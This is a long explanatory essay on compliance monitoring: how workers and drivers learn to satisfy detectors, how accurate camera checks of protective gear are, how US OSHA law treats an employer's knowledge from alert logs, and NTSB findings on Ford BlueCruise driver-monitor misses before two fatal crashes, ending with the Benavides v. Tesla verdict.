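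This price effect differs from displacement of responsibility, though the two are easy to confuse because in both cases people break a rule more often once someone enforces it. Parents who pay to be late still see lateness as their own choice, while workers who have displaced responsibility see their conduct as somebody else's concern. The remedies probably differ too. A large enough fine should deter people who treat it as a price, but a harsher penalty may do little to change workers who no longer feel responsible for their conduct, and could make them behave worse if it seems unfair.

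Automated monitors make the price effect more likely in one respect, because they make small penalties easy to impose. A foreman won't stop work to fine someone the price of a coffee, but software can do it after every breach. If a site charged the scaffolder that much for each minute without a hard hat, he might decide on a hot afternoon that it was worth paying.

### Satisfying the detector

People under a monitor also learn what sets it off. The recorders in the truck studies save a video when they sense a sudden force, such as from hard braking or a swerve. Bell and colleagues explain that drivers learn to "drive softer", which sets off fewer recordings even if they are still using their phones. The vendor normally responds by adjusting the sensitivity. For their study, Bell and colleagues had the vendor draw a separate random sample of videos at a fixed, more sensitive setting. They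 measured the share of those videos that showed risky driving, so that drivers could not improve their results just by setting off fewer recordings.

*Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), an earlier evaluation from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, counted recorded safety events per mile. Over 13 weeks of feedback, these fell by 38% at one trucking company and 52% at another. Part of the drop could come from drivers who drove more gently but still held a phone. There is further reason to doubt the larger drop. Managers at that company mostly skipped the video sessions and sent messages to all drivers at once, for instance about wearing seat belts. The camera facing the driver was blocked there in two recorded events during the four weeks before feedback and in 276 during the 13 weeks of feedback. The evaluation calls this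 sabotage and says nobody knows what those drivers were doing in the cab.

Most workarounds are less blatant. Bell and colleagues mention a study in which ambulance drivers may have got around a seat-belt sensor by fastening the belt behind their backs. The hospital badges recorded only that someone had used a dispenser, so a nurse who gave it a quick press counted the same as one who cleaned both hands properly. On a building site, a hard hat with its strap undone passes the camera check but may come off in a fall.

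Sometimes people put less effort into whatever is hard to observe. Laird paid the same 114 participants a flat wage to correct a spreadsheet full of errors, a job in which quantity is easier to observe than quality. The quality of the work was higher where monitoring was lighter. When Laird then asked for optional feedback, people under closer monitoring were more likely to volunteer but did less of the task. Laird describes the findings on effort as mixed overall, so they are suggestive at most.

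A monitor's own log is therefore a poor guide to whether the monitor works. Recorded breaches fall both when people follow the rule and when they learn to avoid the detector. To tell these apart, a deployer needs a measure that the detector does not produce. The restaurants had revenue, and a hospital could look at infections. For trucks the obvious measure is crashes, but Bell and colleagues left collisions out of their analysis because the vendor, fearing liability, would not score them. NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often have more crashes.

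### What separates good results from bad

In an experiment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants got the cash reward they had been promised. Those under surveillance cheated less when they felt fairly treated. But monitoring itself tends to make a workplace feel less just, Thiel told BRINK News. People report less privacy and less control. Monitoring therefore tends to weaken the sense of fairness that would protect against its side effects, and a driver who cannot contest a false alarm has even less reason to think the system fair.

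The evidence for coaching is strong but limited. Jeffrey Hickman, who co-wrote the 2010 truck evaluation, warned in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking that a company that only installs a recorder will not get the same results. Bell and colleagues' comparison of coaching with the warning light supports this, but they did not compare coaching with punishment, and they did not know what else might happen to a driver who did badly. A private talk with the boss about a video of you texting is coaching, but it may also feel like a warning. The restaurant results suggest that the threat of getting caught can be enough on its own when the misconduct is plain theft and the records can show it. It is less likely to be enough for hand-washing, which nurses may have to do up to 100 times in a shift.

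How long a monitor stays in place also matters, though the evidence from hospitals and trucks seems to conflict. Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?* reports that Virginia Tech researchers followed seven truck fleets for nine months, and then for two months after the monitors were removed. In one fleet, serious safety events were down 64% with the system and 73% after its removal. In another, they were down 37% and then 69%. Bell and colleagues also found that risky driving stayed low after the feedback ended, though their recorders were still in the trucks. The gap in seat-belt use between test and control drivers disappeared, but mostly because the control drivers had started to buckle up more.

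The results may differ because coaching teaches drivers something they keep, while a badge only reminds staff, but this is a guess. Two months is a short time, the published figures cover only two of the seven fleets, and Staats and colleagues had no information on how each hospital managed its staff. The hospital data do show that gains can shrink even while monitoring continues. According to UCLA Anderson Review, hand-washing peaked after 20 months, then declined, and after three years was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, though this was still well above the level before the badges.

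None of these studies tested whether it helps if people can see why a rule exists, but several results suggest it does. Hospital units where staff already washed their hands more often improved more with the badges than other units, which would make sense if monitoring works best as a reminder to people who already care. Coached drivers saw how close they had come to a crash. In a 2025 interview study, *I’m Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, 33 participants described how electronic monitors, including some that track the eyes, could help truck drivers rest and follow the rules on driving hours. None of them brought up privacy. Drivers know the danger of falling asleep at the wheel, and some of these devices warn them when a break is due, so they benefit from being monitored.

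What people say about a monitor in interviews doesn't always match how they behave under it. The same limitation applies to a survey that Thiel and colleagues cite, in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. Still, an explanation takes little effort, and it could matter most in places the monitor doesn't cover. If the scaffolder wears a hard hat only because of the camera, he has no reason to keep it on behind the stair tower, where there is no camera but bolts can still fall.

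## Safety-gear cameras and what an employer is taken to know

When a camera system detects a scaffolder without a hard hat, it also logs the detection. If a falling bolt then injures him, US safety regulators and his lawyers will want to know what his employer knew beforehand, and the log may be the best evidence available. How much it proves depends on how accurately the software interprets images and on what the law counts as knowledge.

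### A helmet in the picture and a helmet on a head

Software that checks protective equipment usually finds the person and the item, then decides whether the person is wearing it. *Automated PPE compliance monitoring in industrial environments using deep learning-based detection* (López, Suárez-Ramírez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system tested at a shipyard in the Canary Islands. One model finds the workers and crops the image around each one. A second searches each cropped image for helmets, vests, gloves, boots and protective suits. A third estimates the worker's pose by marking points such as the nose, shoulders and wrists. Where workers overlap, the system assigns each helmet to the worker whose head is nearest.

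A detector that looks only for helmets can pass a bare-headed worker who is carrying one. Ryu, Akhtamov and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Safety Helmet Compliance Detection via Multimodal Fusion*, tried to prevent this by also locating the worker's nose, eyes and ears. Their software counts a helmet as worn only if one of those points lies inside the box drawn around the helmet, or no farther from it than 0.4 times the length of its shorter side, so a helmet held at the hip does not count.

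This design cut false positives from 91 to 36 compared with a small standard detector. These seem to be cases in which the software wrongly counted a helmet as worn. But the share of properly worn helmets that it recognised also fell, from 95.9% to 93.8%. A site that switched to this design would probably miss fewer bare heads but wrongly flag a few more people wearing helmets. Occupational Health & Safety's *AI System Targets Real-Time Safety Helmet Compliance Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar gain for a closely related system, described that October in *Scientific Reports*. That system produced up to 67% fewer "false compliance alarms" than detectors that look only for helmets.

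Harnesses are harder to check, because a harness works only if its hook is attached to something solid. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Sensing Framework for PPE Detection and Safety Harness Compliance Recognition*, used drone pictures of workers on the tall temporary frames that support wet concrete. Their software pairs each harness with the nearest hook within a plausible rope's length, then checks whether the hook is higher in the picture than the harness. If it finds no hook, it reports the worker as unclipped.

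The detector missed about 15% of hooks, which are small and look like scaffold connectors. A missed hook can lead the software to report a properly clipped worker for a breach. Yao and colleagues' software classified 90.8% of 305 harnesses correctly, but the test used only pictures in which the detector had already found the workers and their equipment, so accuracy on unselected pictures would probably be lower.

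### Why accuracy falls on a working site

López and colleagues first tested their equipment detector on pictures that each showed a single worker, and it recognised 94.6% of the helmets. They then ran the whole system on 227 pictures from a camera on the shipyard's office roof, and it recognised 73.1% of the helmets. They had chosen difficult pictures, all with at least two workers close together and some in shadow or poor light, so the system might do better on an ordinary day.

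Most of the drop came from the system's failure to detect 23% of the 1,277 people in the shipyard pictures. If workers in helmets were no easier to detect than the others, the system recognised about 95% of the helmets on the people it did detect, which is as good as in the first test. A bare-headed worker whom the system misses raises no alert, although a camera that takes many pictures a minute has several chances to detect the same person. A worker whose helmet it fails to recognise would be wrongly reported as bare-headed. That would happen to about one in 20 of the helmeted workers it detects, well above the one in 50 assumed in the earlier example.

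*Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking* lists further causes of error. Heads are small in the picture, and tools and scaffolding often hide part of them. Caps and hoods resemble helmets, the light changes, and moving workers appear blurred. Sites also differ, so a detector trained on one may do worse on another. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) identifies this problem and the cost of retraining as main barriers for companies with few labelled pictures of their own. Differences between sites are another reason to be cautious about test results such as those of Do and Pham.

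Putting the camera at the gate is one way to make safety gear easier to check. *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety* describes a trial on a construction site in which gate cameras checked vests, helmets, chinstraps and goggles. People walking through a gate should be easier to see than people behind netting on the fourth floor, but a gate camera won't show whether someone takes their helmet off an hour later.

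### What the regulator has to prove

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes US employers responsible for protecting their workers from recognised hazards. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) explains that employers cannot delegate that duty to a technology vendor or replace it with an automated tool. A company that buys cameras keeps the whole duty, even if it has claims against the vendor.

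An employer is liable for a breach on site only if the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, proves four things. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, listed them in *John Quinlan v. Secretary, USDOL, et al* (2016): a safety regulation applied, someone violated it, the violation exposed an employee to a hazard, and the employer "knowingly disregarded" the Act's requirements. Despite that wording, OSHA does not have to show that anyone at the company actually knew of the violation.

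Even the second element can be hard to prove from pictures. Employers contest citations before judges of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), and in 2024 one of these judges decided a case against Kenvil Steel. An OSHA inspector driving through New Jersey had photographed four ironworkers on roof decks 15 to 30 feet up. At the time he thought three of them were tied off, but he changed his mind after enlarging the photographs on a computer.

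The judge refused to find a violation for those three. The inspector had taken the photographs from an unknown distance, and steel beams hid the workers from the waist down, so a line clipped near their feet would not have shown. The evidence on the fourth worker was stronger, because the inspector had watched him from head to toe for several minutes and had written down his admission that he had moved and not reconnected his line. A detector's alert with a cropped, distant picture may have the same weakness as the photographs of the first three workers.

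Yao and colleagues explain that Chinese national standards require the anchor point to be above the worker and limit a free fall to 2 metres. Their software would report a breach if a worker clipped to a deck-level line, but the New Jersey judge accepted such a line as one way the three men could have been tied off. A vendor that sells one harness detector in both countries needs to set the detector's rule for each country, or its log will record breaches of a law that does not apply on the site.

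### How hard an employer has to look

The fourth element, knowledge, can be actual or constructive. In the Eleventh Circuit's examples, a supervisor who sees a worker break the rule has actual knowledge, while one who was close enough that he should have seen it, but didn't, has constructive knowledge. OSHA can also prove knowledge by showing that the employer had no adequate safety programme, because misconduct is then foreseeable.

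In the Kenvil case, OSHA argued that the foreman must have seen the unclipped man. But the foreman was on the ground guiding a machine that was moving scrap, and the judge found that OSHA was guessing about what he could see from there. That left the question of whether a reasonably diligent employer would have found out. The Kenvil decision reviews several earlier cases on this question. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes another, in which a gate with a hidden defect crushed a painter.

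| Case | What the employer did to find hazards or breaches | Did OSHA prove a lack of diligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Stahl Roofing (2003) | Supervisors visited at least daily, and safety staff made unannounced visits | No |
| Hackensack Steel (2003) | Did not make its foreman check more often, despite six earlier citations | Yes |
| Thomas Industrial Coatings (2012) | Kept a foreman on site, with weekly walks by a superintendent and random inspections | No |
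| Raymond–San Diego (2023, single judge) | Inspected the work area on three workdays | No |
| Kenvil Steel (2024, single judge) | Kept a foreman on site and hired a consultant to visit routinely | No |

A ruling by a single judge does not bind later cases unless the full Commission reviews it, so the two most recent cases count for less than the others. They still fit the pattern that an employer has to check regularly, and more closely once it has reason to expect breaches, but not constantly. In the Stahl case the Commission called constant supervision an unworkable burden.

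How long a breach lasts therefore matters a great deal. In *Secretary of Labor v. Summit Contracting Group, Inc*, which OSHRC decided in 2022, workers were in breach for 10 to 15 minutes. The company would probably have had to monitor them continuously to catch it, and the Commission said it had never required that of anyone. According to JD Supra, Summit was also only the general contractor and had secondary responsibility for the subcontractors' safety. The Kenvil judge relied on the same reasoning for a breach that lasted 20 minutes at most.

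The Commission worried about the burden of having people supervise other people all day. A camera watches continuously, so an employer with one over the deck can hardly argue that nobody could have been looking, though the employer can still argue that nobody could have answered every alert. Judges may come to expect more diligence from employers who own cameras, or eventually from all employers if cameras become cheap enough, but the cases above do not settle this.

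### When the supervisor's knowledge is the company's

A company can know things only through people, so the law generally treats an employer as knowing what a supervisor knows about a worker's breach. Job titles do not decide who counts as a supervisor for this purpose, and the Commission has included crew leaders. A safety manager who reads alerts in an office and can order people off a roof could well count too.

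The rule becomes controversial when the supervisor commits the violation. In *ComTran* (2013), a foreman dug a trench six feet deep and left a five-foot pile of earth at its edge. OSHA argued that the company knew about the violation because the foreman did. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed, because OSHA would then never have to prove the employer's knowledge separately when a supervisor broke a rule. OSHA must instead show that someone else at the company knew, or that the company could have foreseen the foreman's conduct, for example because its safety standards were lax.

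According to the law firm Ogletree, four other federal appeals courts have ruled the same way. Midpage's *Comtran Group, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Labor* cites a Sixth Circuit decision that went the other way, so an employer's position may depend on where its worksite is.

The exception is narrow. In the Quinlan case, an inspector photographed a foreman and another worker on the edge of a 15-foot wall, both without fall protection. The employer argued that a company loses its "eyes and ears" when its supervisor joins in the violation. The court held that the foreman's knowledge of the other worker's breach still counted as the company's. Keller and Heckman (2022), another law firm, describes a similar Review Commission decision from that year. A supervisor at a company called TNT took part in a whole crew's violations, and the Commission held that TNT knew of them through him, whether or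 not it could have foreseen his behaviour.

Cameras could make *ComTran* less useful to employers. If alerts go to head office as well as to the foreman, the company no longer depends on the foreman to report his own violations. A log showing that he worked unclipped every Tuesday for a month would be good evidence that the company could have foreseen his misconduct.

### The defence of unpreventable employee misconduct

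If OSHA proves all four elements, the employer can still argue that a worker broke the rules in a way it could not have prevented. For this defence, the employer must prove that it had a work rule designed to prevent the violation, taught workers the rule, took steps to discover breaches, and enforced the rule when it found them.

These four points closely resemble the test of an adequate safety programme, which OSHA may have to use to prove knowledge, and judges have confused the two. In *New River Electrical Corp. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2022), as Justia summarises it, a cable shocked a worker after others had skipped the company's safety steps, and two supervisors tried to hide this. The judge upheld the citations because the company had not proved the misconduct defence. The Fourth Circuit reversed because OSHA first had to prove the company's constructive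 knowledge.

Most of the argument in such cases is about what the employer did before the accident. In the case Daniel Construction lost in 1982, workers had failed to tie off many times, a supervisor knew and was not tied off himself, and two of the workers had never received the equipment. Falcon Steel lost in 1993, partly because four of the seven workers on the site were breaking the rule, which the Commission took as a pattern of disregard. Another company, Daniel International, won in 1982 when the Eleventh Circuit rejected the Commission's view that the company had not enforced its rule properly. Discipline after an inspection can count, but only if the employer also disciplined workers beforehand.

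### One fall, with forty alerts and with none

On the scaffolder's site, a roofer steps to an open edge 20 feet up, falls and breaks her back. A federal regulation requires a guardrail, a net or a harness at that height, and she has none of them. OSHA can easily prove the first three elements, so the case depends on what the company knew.

In one version, the camera had sent the supervisor 40 alerts over the previous two weeks about people at that edge without harnesses, several of which showed the roofer. The supervisor opened none of them. The log is strong evidence of constructive knowledge, though it does not prove actual knowledge, because software is not a supervisor and nobody read the alerts. If about a third of the alerts were right, as in the earlier example, around 13 real breaches had occurred in the same place, and the supervisor could have discovered them by opening the alerts.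 The New Jersey case was very different because it involved one man unclipped for a few minutes.

The company could reply that most of the alerts were wrong. This would help if someone had checked a sample and found nearly all of them mistaken, but much less if nobody looked, because the company then had no basis for ignoring them at the time. The company could also rely on *Armstrong Utilities*, a 2021 case. According to Keller and Heckman, the Commission decided there that a supervisor's knowledge of an obvious hazard does not prove knowledge that a worker will unexpectedly expose himself to it. That argument might work if the alerts had only rated the roof edge as dangerous, but it is weak when they show the roofer herself standing there.

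The same log would badly weaken the misconduct defence. Installing the camera was a step towards discovering breaches, but the company did not look at what the camera found and disciplined nobody for any of the roughly 13 breaches.

Forty alerts can also help the employer. Suppose the supervisor had opened each one within minutes, sent people down for their harnesses, and suspended anyone who did it twice. The log would prove that the company had actual knowledge of the earlier breaches, but it would also show, with dates, that the company looked for breaches and enforced its rule. The roofer's last trip to the edge would look more like something the company could not have prevented. If the log showed her there five times with only a mild warning after each, the employer would find it harder to defend itself. In a 2012 case about a window-cleaning firm, a judge found a lack of diligence because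 the owner had fired a man for unsafe habits, then rehired him without making sure he would work safely.

In the other version, the roofer falls and the log is empty. There may have been no earlier breaches, the detector may have failed to find her among the other workers, or the camera may have pointed at the gate. The log would be empty in all three cases, so by itself it proves very little for either side.

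The outcome then depends on what people did. If the supervisor walked the roof twice a day, saw harnesses each time and had no reason to expect trouble, the company is in much the same position as Stahl or Kenvil, and OSHA will probably fail to prove knowledge. If the supervisor stopped walking the roof when the cameras were installed, the cameras are the company's only evidence that it tried to discover violations. OSHA could ask whether anyone had tested the system on that roof. If a test had shown that it misses a quarter of the people there, an empty log would be a poor reason to stop checking in person.

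### Turning the sensitivity down

In the cases above, people rather than cameras watched the worksites. Morgan Lewis predicts what lawyers will argue about alert logs. It sells advice on avoiding the danger and so has an interest in stressing it, but its reasoning follows from the decided cases. It expects injured workers to use repeated alerts as evidence that a company knew of a hazard and accepted it. In places that allow punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, it thinks such claims could reach tens of millions of dollars. These would be civil lawsuits, which follow different rules from OSHA cases, and those sums are far larger than OSHA penalties such as Quinlan's $7,200.

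Morgan Lewis also expects lawyers to ask who changed the alert settings and why. If a company disables alerts or makes the system less sensitive to reduce nuisance alerts, a lawyer may call that "willful blindness", or deliberately choosing not to find out. The safety manager who raised the threshold on the scaffolder's site and told nobody would be easy to accuse of this.

Yet there can be good reasons to raise a threshold. Morgan Lewis says that some systems produce hundreds of alerts in a single shift, and supervisors with alarm fatigue may ignore the real ones. In the earlier table, moving from the middle to the high threshold removed most of the false alarms, but the system missed 15 more breaches in every 100. A manager who wrote down those figures, explained the choice and added a daily walk to catch the extra misses would have evidence of care. The same change would be evidence of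 disregard if the manager made it the week after a bad safety report and added no other check.

Morgan Lewis warns that opponents may accuse a company of destroying evidence if its system routinely deletes some alerts and keeps others, or overwrites its data after an accident. It also predicts that a company with cameras on its showpiece projects but not on its small sites will have to explain why some workers got less protection.

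### Does the law reward employers who do not look?

All this might persuade an employer that it is legally safer not to install cameras. Consider two companies whose workers each spend 15 minutes at a roof edge without a harness. One has no camera, and its foreman is reasonably busy on the ground. Under *Summit*, OSHA would probably fail to prove that this company knew about the violation. The other has a camera that sent an alert in the first minute, which its foreman ignored. OSHA would have a much better case against the second company, even though it spent more on safety.

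The usual reply is that ignorance of a breach does not protect an employer that should have known about it. OSHA can prove knowledge from an inadequate safety programme alone, and an employer that never looks for breaches will struggle to show that its programme is adequate. It also loses the misconduct defence, which requires the employer to have taken steps to discover breaches. Hackensack Steel lost its case because it had not made its foreman check for breaches more often.

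This reply works well for breaches that are long, frequent or in plain view. It works less well for short ones, because a company can satisfy the law with regular walks that will miss most of them. A camera that catches these does expose the employer to a risk it would not otherwise have. But the second company's real problem is that its foreman ignored the alert. If he had responded in the second minute, the worker would have been away from the edge by the third, and the log would have helped the company. Employers who would buy cameras without paying anyone to answer the alerts have the strongest incentive not to look, and their workers would gain the least from the cameras.

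## When a driver monitor fails to warn before a crash

On a building site, the worker at the roof edge and the supervisor who should answer the alert are different people. In a partly automated car, the same person supervises one automated system and is monitored by another. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car gets something wrong. Drivers tend to stop watching, so many of these cars also have a camera that monitors the driver.

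Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The driver remains responsible for spotting hazards and noticing when the automation fails. The camera and its software are a compliance monitor that checks whether drivers follow the rule to keep their eyes on the road. A miss occurs when the monitor classifies a distracted driver as attentive.

Two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph in early 2024, eight days apart. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, recovered data from both cars' driver monitors, so its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) shows in unusual detail how the monitors rated the drivers just before they crashed.

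### What the car leaves to the driver

Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. On most roads with clear lane markings, it requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. On certain mapped highways, they may take their hands off at up to 80 mph as long as they keep looking ahead.

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily disrupts traffic. A separate system, automatic emergency braking, can act at higher speeds, but only when the camera and radar together reach the top confidence level of 5. Ford does not expect them to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. In the second of the two crashes, the level was still 0 a fifth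 of a second before impact.

Ford faced the same choice as the safety manager who set the threshold for hard hats. It accepted more misses to avoid false alarms, and it relied on the driver to catch the misses. In the owner's manual, Ford warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system and tells owners, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." It does not specifically say that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for a stationary vehicle, a strange omission when the driver is the main protection against hitting one.

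### The five-second timer

The monitor's camera sits on top of the steering column. Its software tracks the driver's head and eyes and assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen or the footwell. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. The system classifies drivers as distracted after they look elsewhere for five continuous seconds.

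| Unbroken time looking away | What BlueCruise does |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 seconds | Nothing |
| 5 seconds | Shows a warning on the instrument panel, and adds a chime unless the driver is already looking at that panel |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime for a driver who is still looking at the instrument panel |
| Longer | Sounds a continuous alarm and adds a warning the driver can feel |
| Longer still | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

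At 75 mph, a car travels 550 feet before the first warning. The more serious weakness is that a 0.2-second look at the road resets the timer to zero. A driver could in principle look at the touchscreen for 4.9 seconds at a time, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, for the whole journey without an alert. That driver would see the road about 4% of the time. After some alerts, such as one for looking at the floor, the system requires a longer look at the road, but Ford told the NTSB that such cases are atypical.

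Drivers may not need to know the rule to benefit from it. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Over time, drivers in the study learned the sequence of their car's warnings and found moments when they could do something else. Truck drivers similarly learned to "drive softer" so their recorders would save fewer videos.

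### San Antonio: two alerts, then none

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford hands-free from San Antonio towards Houston at about 75 mph, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of the highway. Investigators could not determine why, though its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda without slowing, and the Honda's driver died.

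The monitor had alerted the Ford driver 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. In the last five seconds it gave no alert. He looked at the touchscreen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the touchscreen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the touchscreen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He therefore saw the road for one second out of five, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (An earlier passage of the NTSB report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, which does not fit this list.)

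Throughout those five seconds, the monitor classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

Nothing suggests that the monitor malfunctioned. None of the driver's looks at the touchscreen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five seconds. Even the two-second limit on single looks in US guidelines for in-car screens would not have helped in those last seconds. A monitor could have caught the pattern only by adding the looks together. The NTSB calculated from the recordings and the two earlier alerts that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

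The monitor's failure to warn was a cause of the crash only if another alert would have prevented it. The driver's response to the alert 8 seconds before impact suggests that another might have made no difference. The Ford was then nearly 900 feet from the Honda, with a clear view of it. The driver had to look up to end the alert, but he did nothing about the Honda.

He may not have looked long enough. It takes time to recognize that a vehicle ahead isn't moving, especially at night, when the main clue is that it appears to grow. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed sudden and obvious ones 57% of the time. The NTSB also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of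 two seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often than those who had looked away briefly.

Another alert that ended after 0.2 seconds might well have produced only another useless glance, but one that continued until he had watched the road for two seconds would have been more likely to work. The case against Ford's design therefore depends at least as much on how easily a driver could end an alert as on the lack of a final one.

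### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving hands-free through roadworks in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had parked a Hyundai behind it to help. Her Ford struck the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota, and both other drivers died. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment.

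The monitor alerted the driver once, 26 seconds before impact. For the last five seconds, it recorded her looking through the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But its photograph from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

To test whether the monitor could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road, investigators sat a volunteer in an identical, parked Ford, in the position shown in the photograph. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the monitor correctly classified his gaze as off the road. When he held up a phone, either upright or sideways, and looked at it, the monitor classified his gaze as on the windscreen. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel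 and the windscreen.

The test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman, but it shows that the error can happen. It does not prove that she was looking at a phone. Investigators could not examine her phone, and her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The NTSB therefore concluded that the monitor "would have permitted" her to use a phone without an alert.

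The camera could not have detected the alcohol, because Ford designed the monitor to detect only distraction. A drunk driver with open eyes and a raised head can pass as attentive. The monitor checks for visible signs of attention, much as a hard-hat detector checks for a helmet and accepts one with its strap undone. The danger is greatest when a driver looks attentive but isn't, as can happen when the driver is drunk, daydreaming or looking at a phone held in line with the road.

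### Faults in the findings, drivers in the probable causes

An NTSB report contains findings, which are numbered conclusions about anything the investigators consider important, and a short statement of the probable cause of each crash. The faults in Ford's monitor appear in the findings, but neither statement of probable cause mentions the monitor.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
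| Fault in the monitor, according to the findings | A brief glance at the road resets the timer | It cannot tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of the road |
| Probable cause | The driver failed to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation | The driver failed to respond because of alcohol and distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
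| Contributing causes | The car could not detect and respond to the Honda; the Honda had stopped in a traffic lane | The driver was about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's speed control was poorly integrated with BlueCruise |

The report does not explain this difference, and none of the four Board members added a separate statement. The omission is not a general NTSB policy, since the agency's 2020 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing cause.

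One possible reason is doubt about what a better monitor would have achieved. The NTSB says only that the failure to count repeated short glances "may have been a factor" in San Antonio. The NTSB is more definite that an attentive driver would have had time to react in both places. Other drivers did avoid the stopped vehicles, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. The treatment of Ford's speed control fits this explanation. A limiter that held the car near 45 mph would have slowed it whatever the driver was doing, while an alert would have worked only if a drunk driver had responded.

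Yet the probable causes are hard to reconcile with the agency's view of drivers. The NTSB report states that decades of research show that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and prone to automation complacency. Homendy told the public meeting that she avoids the lane-centring in her own Subaru because she knows she would get distracted. If most people would eventually stop watching, "the driver failed to respond" is true of each crash but explains little about why such crashes keep happening.

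To prevent further crashes, the NTSB made six new recommendations to Ford, the road safety regulator and the US Department of Transportation, which control the design. It asked Ford to make its driver monitor count accumulated short glances, distinguish the road from objects in front of it, and time its alerts so that drivers spend less time looking away. None of the six was addressed to drivers, although the agency put the drivers' failures first when it explained the crashes.

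### How little the carmaker knew

Ford had little chance of finding out when its driver monitor had failed to warn before a crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum that Ford's staff read, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB got in touch. Ford's cars send data to the company, but the programmes that collect it were not designed to report crashes and do not transmit signs of one, such as an airbag going off.

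The evidence in the cars was also incomplete. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer recorded nothing about the crash, and investigators could not determine why. The monitor's record covered only the five seconds before each impact. Reading it required Ford's help and a tool that is not on sale. Without that help, the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

A carmaker can correct only the missed warnings it hears about. The driver monitor's log may help a driver facing charges if it rates them as attentive, but it would help a prosecutor if it shows ignored alerts. The carmaker controls access to that log. US law requires carmakers to report serious Level 2 crashes they learn of, but it does not require the cars to record how the automation or the driver monitor behaved.

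### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing the fault

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Juries assign fault in those suits, sometimes in percentages, as one did in August 2025 in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. According to a case summary by Quimbee, a legal study service, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and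 one of the pedestrians, but neither alerted McGee nor braked.

The jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and 67% on McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was ordered to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

Driver monitoring was one of the main points in dispute. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the 2019 car judged whether a driver was engaged mainly from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which the plaintiffs called insufficient. Steering force indicates very little about where a driver is looking, and it may not even indicate much about the hands. Before a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system had been on for 37 minutes and had detected force on the wheel for 25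 seconds in total, according to the NTSB.

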